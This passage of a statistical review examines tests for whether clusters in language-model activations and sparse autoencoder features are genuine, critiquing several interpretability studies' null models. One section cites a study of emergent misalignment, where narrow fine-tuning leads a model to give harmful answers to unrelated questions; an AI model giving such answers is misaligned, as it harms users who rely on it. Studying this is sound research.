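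If the assumed σ is wrong, the parts are correlated. Neufeld and colleagues show that for an equal split, their covariance is (true noise variance − assumed noise variance) / 4. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* that this is a serious difficulty for clustering, because the correct variance is the one within each true cluster, which the researcher cannot estimate without knowing the clusters.

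Using the variance of the whole data set instead causes false positives and reduces the test's power. Suppose two equal groups have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 6 apart, so the total variance is 10. Within each group, the two parts then have a correlation of −0.82. If the algorithm wrongly divides one group, the half with higher first parts will have lower second parts, and a two-sided test will find a difference that does not exist. Across the whole data set, the parts are uncorrelated, so clusters found in the first part hardly show up in the second, and the test is less able to detect the real groups. Hivert and colleagues found both problems in simulations.

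Thinning is more promising for failure cases. Neufeld and colleagues note that a single yes-or-no outcome cannot be thinned, so the method doesn't work on a table that records only one attempt per model at each task. But if a researcher runs a model 20 times on every task, and the attempts are independent, the number of failures on each task follows a binomial distribution. The researcher can then thin the data by using ten attempts per task for clustering and the other ten for the test, without having to estimate a variance.

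### Adding randomness to the dendrogram

Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, give every node of a dendrogram a valid p-value by making the clustering slightly random. At each step, their algorithm randomly draws a pair of clusters to join, favoring closer pairs, instead of always joining the closest two. The probability of joining a pair at distance d is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ is a small fraction of the average distance between the clusters available at that step. In a simulation with two groups, the clusters were about as good as those from the ordinary algorithm when this fraction was at most 0.1, but clearly worse when it was 0.25.

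The null hypothesis at a node is that all the items beneath it have the same true mean. The test statistic is the variation between the two joined clusters relative to the variation within them, so the test doesn't require knowing the noise level. The earlier selective tests keep only the values of the statistic that would lead to the same clusters. Wu and colleagues instead weight each possible value by the probability that the random algorithm would have made the same joins. Their method works for any linkage rule. In simulations with 30 items, it was also more powerful than two earlier selective tests, except for small differences under single linkage.

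To choose the number of clusters, the procedure starts at the bottom of the tree and stops at the first join that the test rejects. It divides a total error rate of 0.05 among all the joins. On data without clusters, ordinary p-values led to false clusters in 61% of 2,000 runs, and the new p-values did so in less than 1%. The new rate is far below 5%, probably because most joins in such data involve a small cluster, for which the procedure uses very strict thresholds.

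The guarantee against too many clusters applies only if the tree completes every true cluster before it joins any two of them. Overlapping groups often prevent this. With Wu and colleagues' settings, the procedure also accepts a join without testing it if either cluster contains a tenth of the items or fewer, so a failure mode that covers 5% of cases would be merged into a larger group. In 100 runs on the penguin data, the procedure most often found two clusters, although there were three species.

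### Clusters in a neural network's latent space

Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, study a setup closer to clustering activations. A trained network, the encoder, turns each input into a shorter vector, and k-means clusters those vectors. The noise is in the inputs, and they test whether two clusters have the same average true mean for one input measurement, such as the activity of a gene.

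The test varies the difference in that measurement between the two clusters and tracks how the network's output changes. The encoder uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so its output changes along a straight line until a unit switches on or off. Within each interval between switches, k-means makes comparisons that are quadratic equations the computer can solve. The method combines all the intervals that give the observed clusters and calculates the p-value from a normal distribution truncated to them.

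In simulations with up to 500 items and 1,000 dimensions, the error rate stayed below 5%. The method was also more powerful than a version that used only the interval around the observed data. Mizui and colleagues then tested 1,000 genes in 1,500 immune cells, divided into three clusters. These are the numbers of genes with p-values below 0.05:

| Cells | Pair of clusters | Ordinary test | One interval | All intervals |
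|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | First and second | 507 | 5 | 34 |
| One type | First and third | 426 | 26 | 99 |
| One type | Second and third | 717 | 6 | 78 |
| Three types | First and second | 668 | 436 | 639 |
| Three types | First and third | 452 | 208 | 279 |
| Three types | Second and third | 732 | 656 | 699 |

Mizui and colleagues do not correct for the number of genes tested. If no gene differed, about 50 of the 1,000 would still pass the test by chance, so the 34 to 99 genes found in cells of one type are weak evidence of real differences.

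The theory requires an encoder trained on separate data, and a finished language model may well meet that condition. But a language model's input is text, which does not have normally distributed noise, and its attention layers are not piecewise linear. A sparse autoencoder fits the theory better because its encoder is often a single ReLU layer and its input would be the activations. A researcher who can specify the noise in the activations could then test whether two clusters of autoencoder outputs differ along a chosen direction in the activations.

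### What could the noise be in a language model?

The only measurement noise in an activation for a fixed prompt is rounding. If the test treats rounding as the noise, almost any two prompts have different true means. The null hypothesis of equal means is then false for almost every grouping, so rejecting it is not evidence that the clusters are real.

Wording is a more useful source of noise. The true mean for a question would be its average activation over many paraphrases, and the differences between paraphrases would be the noise. With several paraphrases of each question, a researcher can estimate the covariance of this noise directly or, better, cluster the questions using one set of paraphrases and compare the clusters using another. If the paraphrases are independent, the second approach has the advantages of thinning without requiring normal noise or a known variance. Several sampled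 answers to each question could serve the same purpose.

The noise could also be the variation between prompts of the same kind. Similarly, Gao and colleagues estimated the covariance for the memory T cells from 9,303 other cells of that type. To test whether 600 arithmetic prompts form subgroups, a researcher could estimate the covariance from several thousand other arithmetic prompts. Those other prompts must be of a single kind, because if they contain the same subgroups, the estimate will be too large and the test will lose power.

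The meaning of a rejection depends on which variation the researcher counts as noise. Suppose the activations of many questions, measured along one direction, form a single normal distribution with no groups. Wording accounts for 10% of the variance, and real differences between the questions account for the rest. If the researcher splits the distribution at its mean and counts only the variation from wording as noise, the selective test will reject equal means at the 0.05 level about 74% of the time. These rejections are correct, since the questions in the two halves do differ on average. SigClust, if correctly calibrated, would reject only about 5% of the time, because its null hypothesis of a single normal distribution is compatible with real differences between questions. If the researcher instead counts all the variation between questions as noise, the selective test also rejects only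 5% of the time.

A smooth gradient is enough to make the means of two groups unequal, even if the prompts don't fall into separate kinds. The null hypothesis of one Gaussian cloud is therefore more suitable for testing whether they do. Selective tests are better suited to claims about how two groups differ, such as the claim that one group of questions activates a particular feature more strongly than another.

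## What goes wrong when the data are not Gaussian, and what can replace the Gaussian null?

A test can reject a single Gaussian cloud even when the data form only one group, because a group of some other shape can also split more tightly than a Gaussian. SigClust may not count evenly spread or heavy-tailed data, such as samples from a Cauchy or a t distribution, as one cluster. Huang and colleagues mention significant p-values for points spread evenly over a disc and recommend running diagnostic checks alongside the test.

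The cluster index explains the result for the disc. Cutting a disc through the middle removes 36% of the variance, while the best cut of a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions removes only 32%. The same calculation for other shapes without groups gives these values for large samples:

| Data without groups | Lowest index | Gaussian with the same variances |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly along a line | 0.25 | 0.36 |
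| Spread evenly around a ring | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Spread evenly over a disc | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Spread evenly over a sphere's surface in five dimensions | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, on a line | 0.59 | 0.36 |

SigClust rejects when the index of the data is lower than the Gaussian's, so with enough data it would reject the first four. The t distribution has a higher index than the Gaussian, which makes real groups harder to detect.

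### How activations differ from a Gaussian cloud

Activations often vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. As explained earlier, a dominant direction lowers the cluster index, and SigClust allows for this by simulating Gaussian data with the same variance in that direction. But the dominant direction also makes the result depend on the shape of the data along it. For example, if the data are spread evenly along a direction that has 90% of the variance, the index is 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a Gaussian. If that direction has 1% of the variance, the two indices differ by only about 0.001.

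Heavy tails can make SigClust either too conservative or too ready to report clusters. Both versions of the test were conservative when Shen and colleagues applied them to unclustered data from a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and from a Poisson distribution. They argue that the Gaussian is a cautious null because many other distributions have a higher index. This holds for moderately heavy tails, but not for evenly spread data or when a few points are extremely far away. If 99 points come from a standard normal distribution and one lies at 100, 2-means isolates that point and the index falls to about 0.01, far below the Gaussian's 0.36. Language models can produce a few such extreme activations, particularly at the start of a text, so a researcher should check whether a handful of vectors causes the split.

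Scaling every vector to unit length puts all the points on the surface of a sphere. Clustering by cosine similarity does this implicitly. For a round cloud in 1,000 dimensions, scaling hardly matters because the points already lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. For a cloud with one dominant axis, scaling can create two groups. For example, if a Gaussian centred at the origin has a variance of 10,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 999, most points sit near one of two opposite poles after scaling. The scaled points have an index of 0.375, while a Gaussian with the same variances as the scaled data would have an index of 0.56. If the original cloud lies well to one side of the origin, nearly all the points end up near the same pole, so scaling doesn't create two groups.

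One remedy is to fit the Gaussian to the raw activations, simulate from it, and scale the simulated vectors before clustering them. The simulated data then contain any groups that the scaling creates. The same approach works for sparse autoencoder codes if the simulated activations are run through the encoder.

Those codes are far from Gaussian because almost all of their entries are zero. With 512 features and four active at a time, more than 99% are zero. SigClust finds clusters in such data even when the features switch on and off independently. With ten such features of equal variance, the best split separates items by whether one feature is on or off. This removes all of that feature's variance within each cluster, so the index is 0.90, compared with 0.94 for a Gaussian cloud.

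Sparse codes also disable SigClust's eigenvalue thresholding. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikipedia's software, a user of the R package reported running it on about 20,000 rows in which roughly half the entries were zero. The median absolute deviation was therefore zero, and so was the estimate of the background noise. When that estimate is zero, hard thresholding, soft thresholding and the combined method all return the sample eigenvalues unchanged. The sample eigenvalues make the test too conservative when there are fewer items than dimensions.

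### Concepts that lie on curves

A model may also represent a concept as a continuous range. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for prompts that varied mainly in one concept, such as age, temperature or colour. These activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces. Colours formed a curved bowl with hue varying around it, and the days of the week formed a ring. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the Wednesday activations to the centre of the Thursday ones, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually.

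A clustering algorithm will cut such a curve into pieces, and the pieces may well pass SigClust, since evenly filled lines and rings both have a lower cluster index than a Gaussian. This is harmless for the days of the week, because a taxonomy can list all seven, but for temperature the boundaries between "cold", "mild" and "hot" would come from the algorithm.

Sparse autoencoders can split up a continuous concept before any clustering starts. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. A small set of features can span the space that contains the whole curve, with the same features active at every point. Or each feature can respond to one stretch of the curve, so that together the features cover it. In the second case, items from distant stretches share no active features, so clustering the codes can divide one continuous concept into several groups. Bhalla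 and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two in a fragmented way. Many different sets of these local features can cover the same curve, which may be part of the reason autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features.

### Tokens and answers that are not independent

All of these tests simulate or assume independent items, but tokens from the same document are not independent, nor are answers to the same prompt. Suppose a researcher samples 50 answers to each of eight prompts and clusters the 400 activations. If the answers to a prompt resemble each other, the data form up to eight clumps, and almost any test will reject a single Gaussian. The clumps are real, but they correspond to prompts rather than kinds of behaviour. Prompts written from one template can cause the same problem.

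*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is a good example of how to handle such data, although it is not a clustering study. It is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the main experiment, three training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model produced 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, and 27.7% of the answers were misaligned. Eight prompts supplied 50 answers per run and the others four each. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference and reports a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If all the answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%. The wider interval implies that the 2,100 answers carry about as much information about the rate as 170 independent answers would.

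A researcher who clusters activations can follow the same principle by averaging the vectors for each prompt or document, or by keeping one vector from each. If the researcher keeps all the vectors, the null needs two levels. The simulation draws a centre for each prompt from one Gaussian, then uses a second Gaussian to scatter as many answers around that centre as the prompt has in the real data. The simulated data then have as many clumps as the real data, so only additional grouping among the prompts counts as evidence of clusters.

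### Large samples and small departures

No real data set is exactly Gaussian, so a large enough sample will always lead to a rejection if the test can detect the kind of departure present. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* proves that for an elongated Gaussian, the random variation in the cluster index shrinks with the square root of the number of items. (Keefe and Marron found that the paper's formula for this variation only starts to match simulations at tens of thousands of items, so simulating the null remains safer.)

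Cutting off the tails of a one-dimensional normal distribution at three standard deviations removes only one point in 370 and lowers the index from 0.363 to 0.357. A plot would show no difference, and nobody would say the distribution contains two groups. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the index is about 0.34 divided by the square root of the sample size. With 3,000 independent items, the change is about one standard deviation of the index, so the test would usually not reject. With about 7,500, it would reject half the time. With 3.9 million, the number of token vectors in the study described at the start, the change is about 38 standard deviations. Those tokens came from just 3,000 documents, so counting tokens instead of documents could by itself change the result from insignificant to overwhelming.

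Researchers should therefore also report an effect size, which measures how large a difference is regardless of sample size. For SigClust, a simple choice is the share of variance that the split removes, reported alongside the average share for the simulated data. In the example with shortened tails, the split removes 64.3% of the variance, and a Gaussian split removes 63.7%. A split between two normal groups four standard deviations apart would remove 81%. The z-score that Keefe and Marron recommend for ranking splits is not an effect size because it grows with the sample size, so a split of 10,000 items can have a higher z-score than a much clearer split of 100.

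Nadaf's study also shows how a very low p-value can accompany a small effect. It compares the first step of training on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material, and measures how strongly each pushes the model towards misaligned answers on 75 prompts. The insecure version pushed more strongly on 69% of the prompts. The p-value was 0.0001, the lowest that a test with 10,000 random rearrangements can resolve. But the effect size, Cliff's delta, was only 0.075. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. A delta of 0.075 means that a random value from the insecure version would exceed one from the teaching version about 54% of the time. The difference is consistent within prompts but small compared with the differences between prompts, and Nadaf describes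 it as "consistent rather than large".

A large ratio to a null can be as misleading as a low p-value if the null is too easy to beat. Nadaf extracted directions in activation space that distinguish a reckless persona from a careful one, separately for four topics. The directions for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. But directions for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more across topics (0.80, compared with 0.51 for the persona). The persona and style directions overlapped with each other by only 0.18, which is a more informative comparison. A null that shares more of the network's ordinary structure, such as the randomised-network null, can also be harder to beat than random directions.

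### Bootstrap tests for compact groups

In 2012, Maitra, Melnykov and Lahiri replaced the Gaussian with a looser definition of a cluster, which Huang and colleagues describe as a sample from a compact distribution with one peak and equal spread in every direction. The test simulates such clusters with a bootstrap that assumes no particular formula for their density. Its null can also contain several clusters. According to *The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026), the test checks whether a division into a given number of clusters is stronger than a smaller number of round or elliptical clusters would produce. A researcher could therefore use it to compare five failure types with four, whereas SigClust compares two clusters with one.

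The method needs more items than dimensions because it estimates the covariance matrix. It therefore can't be used on a few hundred 1,000-dimensional embeddings unless the researcher first reduces their dimension. It also depends on the groups being compact, so heavy tails can cause false positives, as the simulations below show.

### Tests against a single peak

Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, keep SigClust's cluster index but compare it with data that have a single peak. Their method builds these data in five steps:

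1. Scale each measurement to a variance of 1, and smooth its distribution just enough to leave one peak.
2. Draw new values from the smoothed distribution of each measurement, adjusted to keep the same variance.
3. Combine the values so that the measurements have the same covariances as in the real data.
4. Cluster the new data in the same way as the real data and calculate the index.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the observed index with the simulated ones.

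If a measurement is spread evenly, its simulated version will be nearly even too, so an even spread alone should not make the test reject the null. The first step uses the same idea as Silverman's test.

Helgeson and Bair compared several tests on data without groups. The first three columns below come from 100 simulated data sets each, the last from 50. The sphere has 1,000 points on its surface in five dimensions. The next two have 200 items and 100 measurements. In the correlated data, 40 of the measurements are related, and the heavy-tailed data come from a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The box has 500 items with 50 evenly spread measurements and 25 normal ones, which they split with Ward's linkage. The entries are the percentages of data sets in which each test reported clusters at the 0.05 level:

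| Test | Sphere | Correlated normal | Heavy-tailed | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigClust, sample estimate | 41 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| SigClust, soft | – | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| SigClust, hard | 83 | 89 | 0 | 100 |
| SHC | – | – | – | 92 |
| Compact groups | 0 | 0 | 98 | 92 |
| Single-peaked reference | 7 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| In-group proportion | 1 | 98 | 1 | 92 |
| Principal curve | 98 | 27 | 84 | 100 |

The result for SHC matters most for a taxonomy built from a dendrogram. SHC found almost no false clusters in the Gaussian simulations of Kimes and colleagues, but it reported clusters in 46 of these 50 boxes. The single-peaked reference did best overall, though its 24% rate for the box is nearly five times the intended rate. One likely reason is that smoothing rounds off the box's edges. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the method, and it covers only a few kinds of data.

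For data with many dimensions, Helgeson and Bair first select the measurements that differ most between the two clusters, then cluster again using only those. This greatly improved detection. When 30 of 100 items differed from the rest in 50 of 10,000 measurements, their test found the groups in 8 of 10 data sets and SigClust found them in none. But the method does not repeat the selection on the simulated data, which could make the real data look more clustered by comparison. The test gave no false positives on 30 unclustered data sets, ten of each of three kinds, but ten are too few to rule out a false-positive rate well above 5% for each kind.

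Their paper notes that no single-peaked distribution is the hardest to tell from clusters in every case, so the analyst has to choose a reference distribution. They also warn against using the test on yes-or-no measurements, which naturally have two peaks, and note that outliers strongly affect the index. Sparse feature codes have both problems. A later version of the method, described on the CRAN page for the R package *UNPaC*, reproduces the relationships between measurements with a Gaussian copula, which links variables while keeping the shape of each one's distribution.

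Reducing the data to one dimension makes it easier to count peaks, but the reduction can also create them. The principal-curve method in the table, by Ahmed and Walther, fits a flexible curve through the data and applies Silverman's test to the positions along it. It reported clusters in 71% of data sets whose measurements were all independent and normal.

Applying the dip test, another test for a single peak, to the distances between pairs of items avoids fitting a curve. It also handles rings well, because the distances between points on a ring have one peak. Two random points are most likely to be nearly a full diameter apart, and shorter distances are steadily rarer. But each of a ring's coordinates has two peaks, one at either end, so the method of Helgeson and Bair would tend to reject a ring.

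Density estimates can provide evidence for particular clusters. SAS's *The MODECLUS Procedure*, the manual for a clustering routine, describes a test that compares the highest density inside each cluster with the highest density on its boundary. This is closer to what most people mean by a gap between groups. According to the manual, the test protects against finding too many clusters, but no test can protect against finding too few without much stronger assumptions. The method counts neighbours within a fixed radius, which works poorly for activations with thousands of dimensions because a small radius contains almost no points and a large one contains nearly all of them.

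### Comparing distances within and between groups

*U-statistical inference for hierarchical clustering* (Valk and Cybis, 2018) tests for clusters without specifying their shape. For any division of the items into two groups, the method uses U-statistics, which are averages over pairs, to compare the distance between the groups with the distances within them. It estimates how much this comparison would vary for random divisions, then finds the division with the largest standardised value. If this division is not significant, the method treats the items as one group. Otherwise it splits them and repeats the test on each part, with the family-wise correction that SHC uses. It can also separate a single outlier from the rest.

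Choosing the best of all possible divisions requires a strict threshold. Twenty items can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways. If each division were an independent test, the best result would have to exceed about 5.2 standard deviations to be significant at the 0.05 level. Valk and Cybis calculate the threshold as if the divisions were independent, which makes it stricter than necessary because two divisions that differ by one item give almost the same result.

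A more serious problem arises when one direction dominates. The method assumes that the result for a random division follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable when many weakly related dimensions contribute to the distances but wrong when the items effectively lie on a line. For 20 points from one normal distribution on a line, using squared distances, the best division scores about 8 standard deviations. This is well above the threshold of 5.2, so the test would wrongly report two groups. Activations with a few dominant directions may come close to this case, so the test is not necessarily safe for them, even though it does not assume the data are Gaussian.

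### SigClust after multidimensional scaling

Shen and colleagues' version of SigClust first places the items in one or two dimensions. It still simulates from a Gaussian, but they describe its null more broadly as a single-peaked distribution because the test remained conservative for t and Poisson data. It also did better on 100 head and neck tumours tested alone, a group that should not split further, giving a p-value of 0.42 where SigClust with soft thresholding gave 0.003.

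Shen and colleagues extend the method to choose the number of clusters. They calculate an index for two, three, four and five clusters, correct the p-values for multiple tests, and choose the number with the lowest p-value if any is significant. For the three cancers in the SHC example, their method correctly selected three clusters, while the same extension of ordinary SigClust selected two. For four subtypes of breast cancer, their method selected three and ordinary SigClust selected five.

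However, reducing the number of dimensions can make continuous concepts look more clustered. A ring in two dimensions has an index of 0.59, not far below the Gaussian's 0.68. When the ring is projected onto a single axis, its points bunch at the two ends and the index falls to 0.19, compared with 0.36 for a Gaussian. Two normal groups four standard deviations apart also have an index of 0.19. Because the test keeps the lowest index it finds, it could easily report two groups for the days of the week or for hues.

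### Comparing two imperfect models

*Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* assumes that neither a single Gaussian nor a mixture of two is exactly right. It fits both models to half of the data and tests on the other half whether the mixture is closer to the true distribution. The test rejects the single Gaussian only if the mixture describes the held-out items better, so a large sample does not lead to a rejection merely because the data are not Gaussian.

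Two Gaussians can fit the data better than one even when there are not two groups. If points lie evenly along a line, for example, two overlapping Gaussians describe them better because a single Gaussian puts too many points in the middle. The test was also weak in the simulation by Shen and colleagues described earlier, in which the two groups do not differ along the data's longest axis. It suits data with many items and few dimensions, since a Gaussian mixture in 1,000 dimensions has far too many parameters to fit.

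### The gap statistic

The gap statistic of Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) replaces the Gaussian with points drawn uniformly at random from a box. For each number of clusters k, the gap is the average logarithm of the within-cluster sum of squares over many simulated datasets, minus the same logarithm for the real data. The researcher chooses the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, after allowing for simulation error. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can return a single cluster.

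The result depends on the shape of the box. Suppose two measurements from one normal group have a correlation of 0.99. If the sides of the box follow the two measurements, the box is square, and splitting the points inside it removes 38% of their variance. Splitting the real data removes 63%, so the statistic would wrongly indicate clusters. Pérez-Reche also describes a box whose sides follow the data's principal axes. This box is long and thin, splitting the points inside it removes 75% of their variance, and the statistic correctly indicates one group.

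This comparison is harder to pass than SigClust's. Two normal groups of equal size on a line have a lower index than evenly spread points only if their centres are more than about three standard deviations apart. The gap statistic therefore avoids splitting evenly spread data but misses groups whose centres are closer than this. It estimates the number of clusters but doesn't give a p-value.

Pérez-Reche's method, ElbowSig, does give a p-value for each number of clusters. It divides the improvement from adding the k-th cluster by the improvement from adding the next one, and subtracts 1. A high value means that adding clusters beyond k helps much less, which is the "elbow" that researchers often look for by eye in a plot. ElbowSig compares this value with values from simulated data that fill a box evenly, and it can control the false discovery rate across all values of k. It works with k-means,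 hierarchical clustering and mixture models, and it can report several levels of grouping in one data set. But because the null is still an evenly filled box, a significant elbow is evidence that the data don't fit that null, not direct evidence of a gap between groups.

### Why stability is not enough

Some researchers avoid choosing a null distribution by checking whether the same clusters reappear in new samples. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál criticised this approach in 2006 because a clustering with a single best solution becomes stable in large samples whether or not the groups are real.

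Points spread evenly along a line contain no groups, but their clusters are stable. For any k, the single best solution cuts the line into k equal pieces, so large enough samples will give nearly the same two, three or ten clusters every time. Points spread evenly around a ring also contain no groups. Their clusters change from sample to sample for every k, but only because the ring is symmetric and the k pieces can start anywhere.

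Stability can also favour the wrong number of real groups. If three tight groups lie on a line and two of them are closer to each other than to the third, k-means with k = 2 will merge the closer pair in every large sample, so the result is stable even though it misses a group.

The in-group proportion in the earlier table, a measure by Kapp and Tibshirani, assigns new items to the clusters found before and counts how many have a nearest neighbour in the same cluster. In simulations with correlated normal data and no real clusters, it found two reproducible clusters in 98 of 100 data sets. This happened because the correlations stretch the data along one axis, k-means cuts across that axis at nearly the same place each time, and the method's null ignores the correlations. When there were two normal groups, with 50 of the 200 items shifted by two standard deviations in 30 measurements, it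 found both reproducible in only 14 of 100 data sets. SigClust and the tests based on compact groups and a single peak found the two groups every time.

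## How strong is the evidence for clusters inside language models?

A search of arXiv for SigClust found no study that applies it to a language model's activations, but the search did not cover SHC, pvclust or work published elsewhere. Researchers who report clusters inside language models have instead compared them with groups filled at random, shuffled labels or randomised networks, and some have used ordinary t-tests. These methods can give good evidence that activations carry information about a category, but they give much weaker evidence that the activations form separate groups.

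### Solutions to mathematics problems

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* tests whether models organise mathematics by topic, such as algebra or geometry, or by approach, such as checking every case or setting up an equation. Eight models each solved 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers then ran each solution back through the model and recorded three numbers for every part of the network. Two measure the size of the activations, and the third multiplies this size by the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if that part's weights changed.

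They reduced these measurements to 20 dimensions and ran k-means on each of the 40 combinations of model and source. For each combination, they compared the silhouette of the k-means groups with those of 200 random partitions with the same group sizes. The k-means groups had the higher silhouette in all 8,000 comparisons, which gives a p-value of 1/201 for each combination. The paper concludes that "the clusters are real".

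This random-partition null is too easy to beat. A random partition scatters each group across the whole cloud, so a typical point is about as far from its own group as from any other, and the silhouette is close to zero. K-means puts neighbouring points together, so it will score higher on almost any data.

A single round Gaussian cloud has no groups, yet it would pass this test practically every time. Suppose we draw 200 points from such a cloud in 20 dimensions. A random split into two groups of 100 removes 0.5% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, and the best of 200 random splits removes about 1%. By the theorem of Huang and colleagues, the best two-way split of the full distribution removes 2/π of the variance along one of the 20 axes, or 3.2% of the total, which is 17 standard deviations above the random average. In a sample of 200 points,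 the best split removes even more, probably over 5%, because the points always spread further along some axis by chance.

The random-partition null uses unclustered comparison data. SigClust avoids this problem by clustering its simulated data too, and Keefe and Marron note that the test is strictly valid only if it does.

Another result in the paper points to the same problem. To check whether activations add anything beyond the text, the researchers also clustered the solutions by the words they contain. All 40 of these clusterings passed the test too, which the researchers take as confirmation that both kinds of data contain real clusters. But the two sets of clusters were very different, with about 82% of the text clusters consisting mainly of one topic, compared with 37% of the activation clusters. Both kinds of data may contain real clusters, but the test can't help decide whether they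 do, because all 80 clusterings passed it.

The silhouettes were modest, with a mean of 0.204 and a range from 0.123 to 0.323. A single Gaussian cloud split in two can reach 0.2 if about 40% of its variance lies along one axis and the rest is spread over many others. The study used at least five groups, so its silhouettes are not directly comparable with that figure. A fair test would be to simulate Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real measurements, then apply the same scaling, dimensionality reduction and search for the number of groups.

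### What the judges and prompts add

The study's test of cluster coherence is better evidence than its random partitions. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each judged the five solutions closest to the centre of every cluster. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five followed the same specific approach, and a label that only named the topic did not count. The judges rated 82% and 77% of the 225 clusters coherent, compared with 6% and 11% of control sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters. In one coherent cluster, the model under study had solved problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory by turning the conditions into equations and eliminating variables in all five solutions.

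This is good evidence that solutions with similar activations tend to use similar approaches. It is weaker evidence for separate groups, because the five solutions nearest a cluster's centre are also close to one another, while the controls can come from anywhere. If approaches varied smoothly, five neighbouring solutions would still have a lot in common. A stricter control would take a random solution and its four nearest neighbours. If those sets were just as coherent, the clusters' coherence would not be evidence of separate groups.

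The last experiment changed the approach directly. It used 50 problems, with 130 prompts that requested particular valid approaches and 100 paraphrases that changed only the wording. The researchers counted how many problems had approach prompts in at least two clusters, and how many paraphrases stayed in the original prompt's cluster.

Those two rates are hard to compare. A problem had 2.6 approach prompts on average, and a single stray one is enough to split it. If approach prompts left the original cluster only as often as paraphrases do, and independently of one another, the chance of a split with two prompts would be at most 1 − p², where p is the share of paraphrases that stayed. With three prompts it would be at most 1 − p³. The last two columns give these limits:

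| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Problems that split | Limit for two prompts | Limit for three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 64% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 64% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78% | 60% | 39% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 82% | 94% | 33% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 96% | 77% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 76% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 70% | 84% | 51% | 66% |
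| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 72% | 78% | 48% | 63% |

In all eight models, more problems split across clusters than rewording alone would explain, so the requested approach does seem to affect the activations. The effect is large for Ministral 8B but barely visible for the smallest Qwen model, given a standard error of about seven percentage points with 50 problems. The study counts its hypothesis as confirmed in every model except Mistral 7B, where too many paraphrases changed cluster.

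Some of the movement may come from differences in solution length. A different approach can make a solution longer, and averaging over more tokens tends to shrink the gradient because the tokens' contributions partly cancel. Comparing only solutions of similar length would help rule this out.

The researchers also ran k-means again on the 280 solutions from the experiment, so they tested new clusters rather than the 225 that the judges had read. And even if solutions ranged smoothly from step-by-step arithmetic to algebra, with no gap between them, a request for algebra would often move a solution across a cluster boundary. The experiment therefore supports the claim that approach shapes activations, but it does not show that approaches form distinct kinds. The researchers are more careful in the paper's limitations section than in its results, since they call the clusters descriptive and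 say that they are not a unique taxonomy.

### Features that fire together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They grouped the features once by co-occurrence, meaning how often two features were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, and once using only the angles between the features' directions. With two groups, the co-occurrence method separated features active mostly on code and mathematics from those active mostly on English prose. Li and colleagues call such groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

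They then measured how well the two groupings matched. The match was 954 standard deviations above the chance level they found by shuffling the labels of the geometric groups. In another test, a classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions. The paper concludes that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

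These tests show that features which fire together tend to point in similar directions, and chance cannot explain a result of that size. But this can happen without separate groups. Suppose the features ranged evenly from pure code to pure prose, and both their directions and their co-occurrence depended on their position in that range. Each method would split the range near the middle, so the groupings would match. Shuffling the labels would destroy the match, and a classifier could easily learn which half a feature came from. Both tests would therefore give overwhelming results even with no gap between the two halves.

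The number of standard deviations also depends heavily on the number of features. With 16,000 features and two equal groups in each grouping, the match would be about 950 standard deviations above chance if 64% of features fell into corresponding groups, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. The real match may have been closer, but 954 standard deviations is not enough to show that it was.

Li and colleagues also compared the features with a Gaussian that has the same covariance, which is closer to the comparison SigClust makes. They estimated the features' entropy, which measures how unpredictably the points are spread, and subtracted it from the Gaussian's entropy. They call the difference "clustering entropy" and conclude that the features are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers.

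However, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so every other shape scores above zero. In one dimension, two normal groups with centres four standard deviations apart score 0.17, and evenly spread points with no groups score 0.18.

### Clusters that persist in larger models

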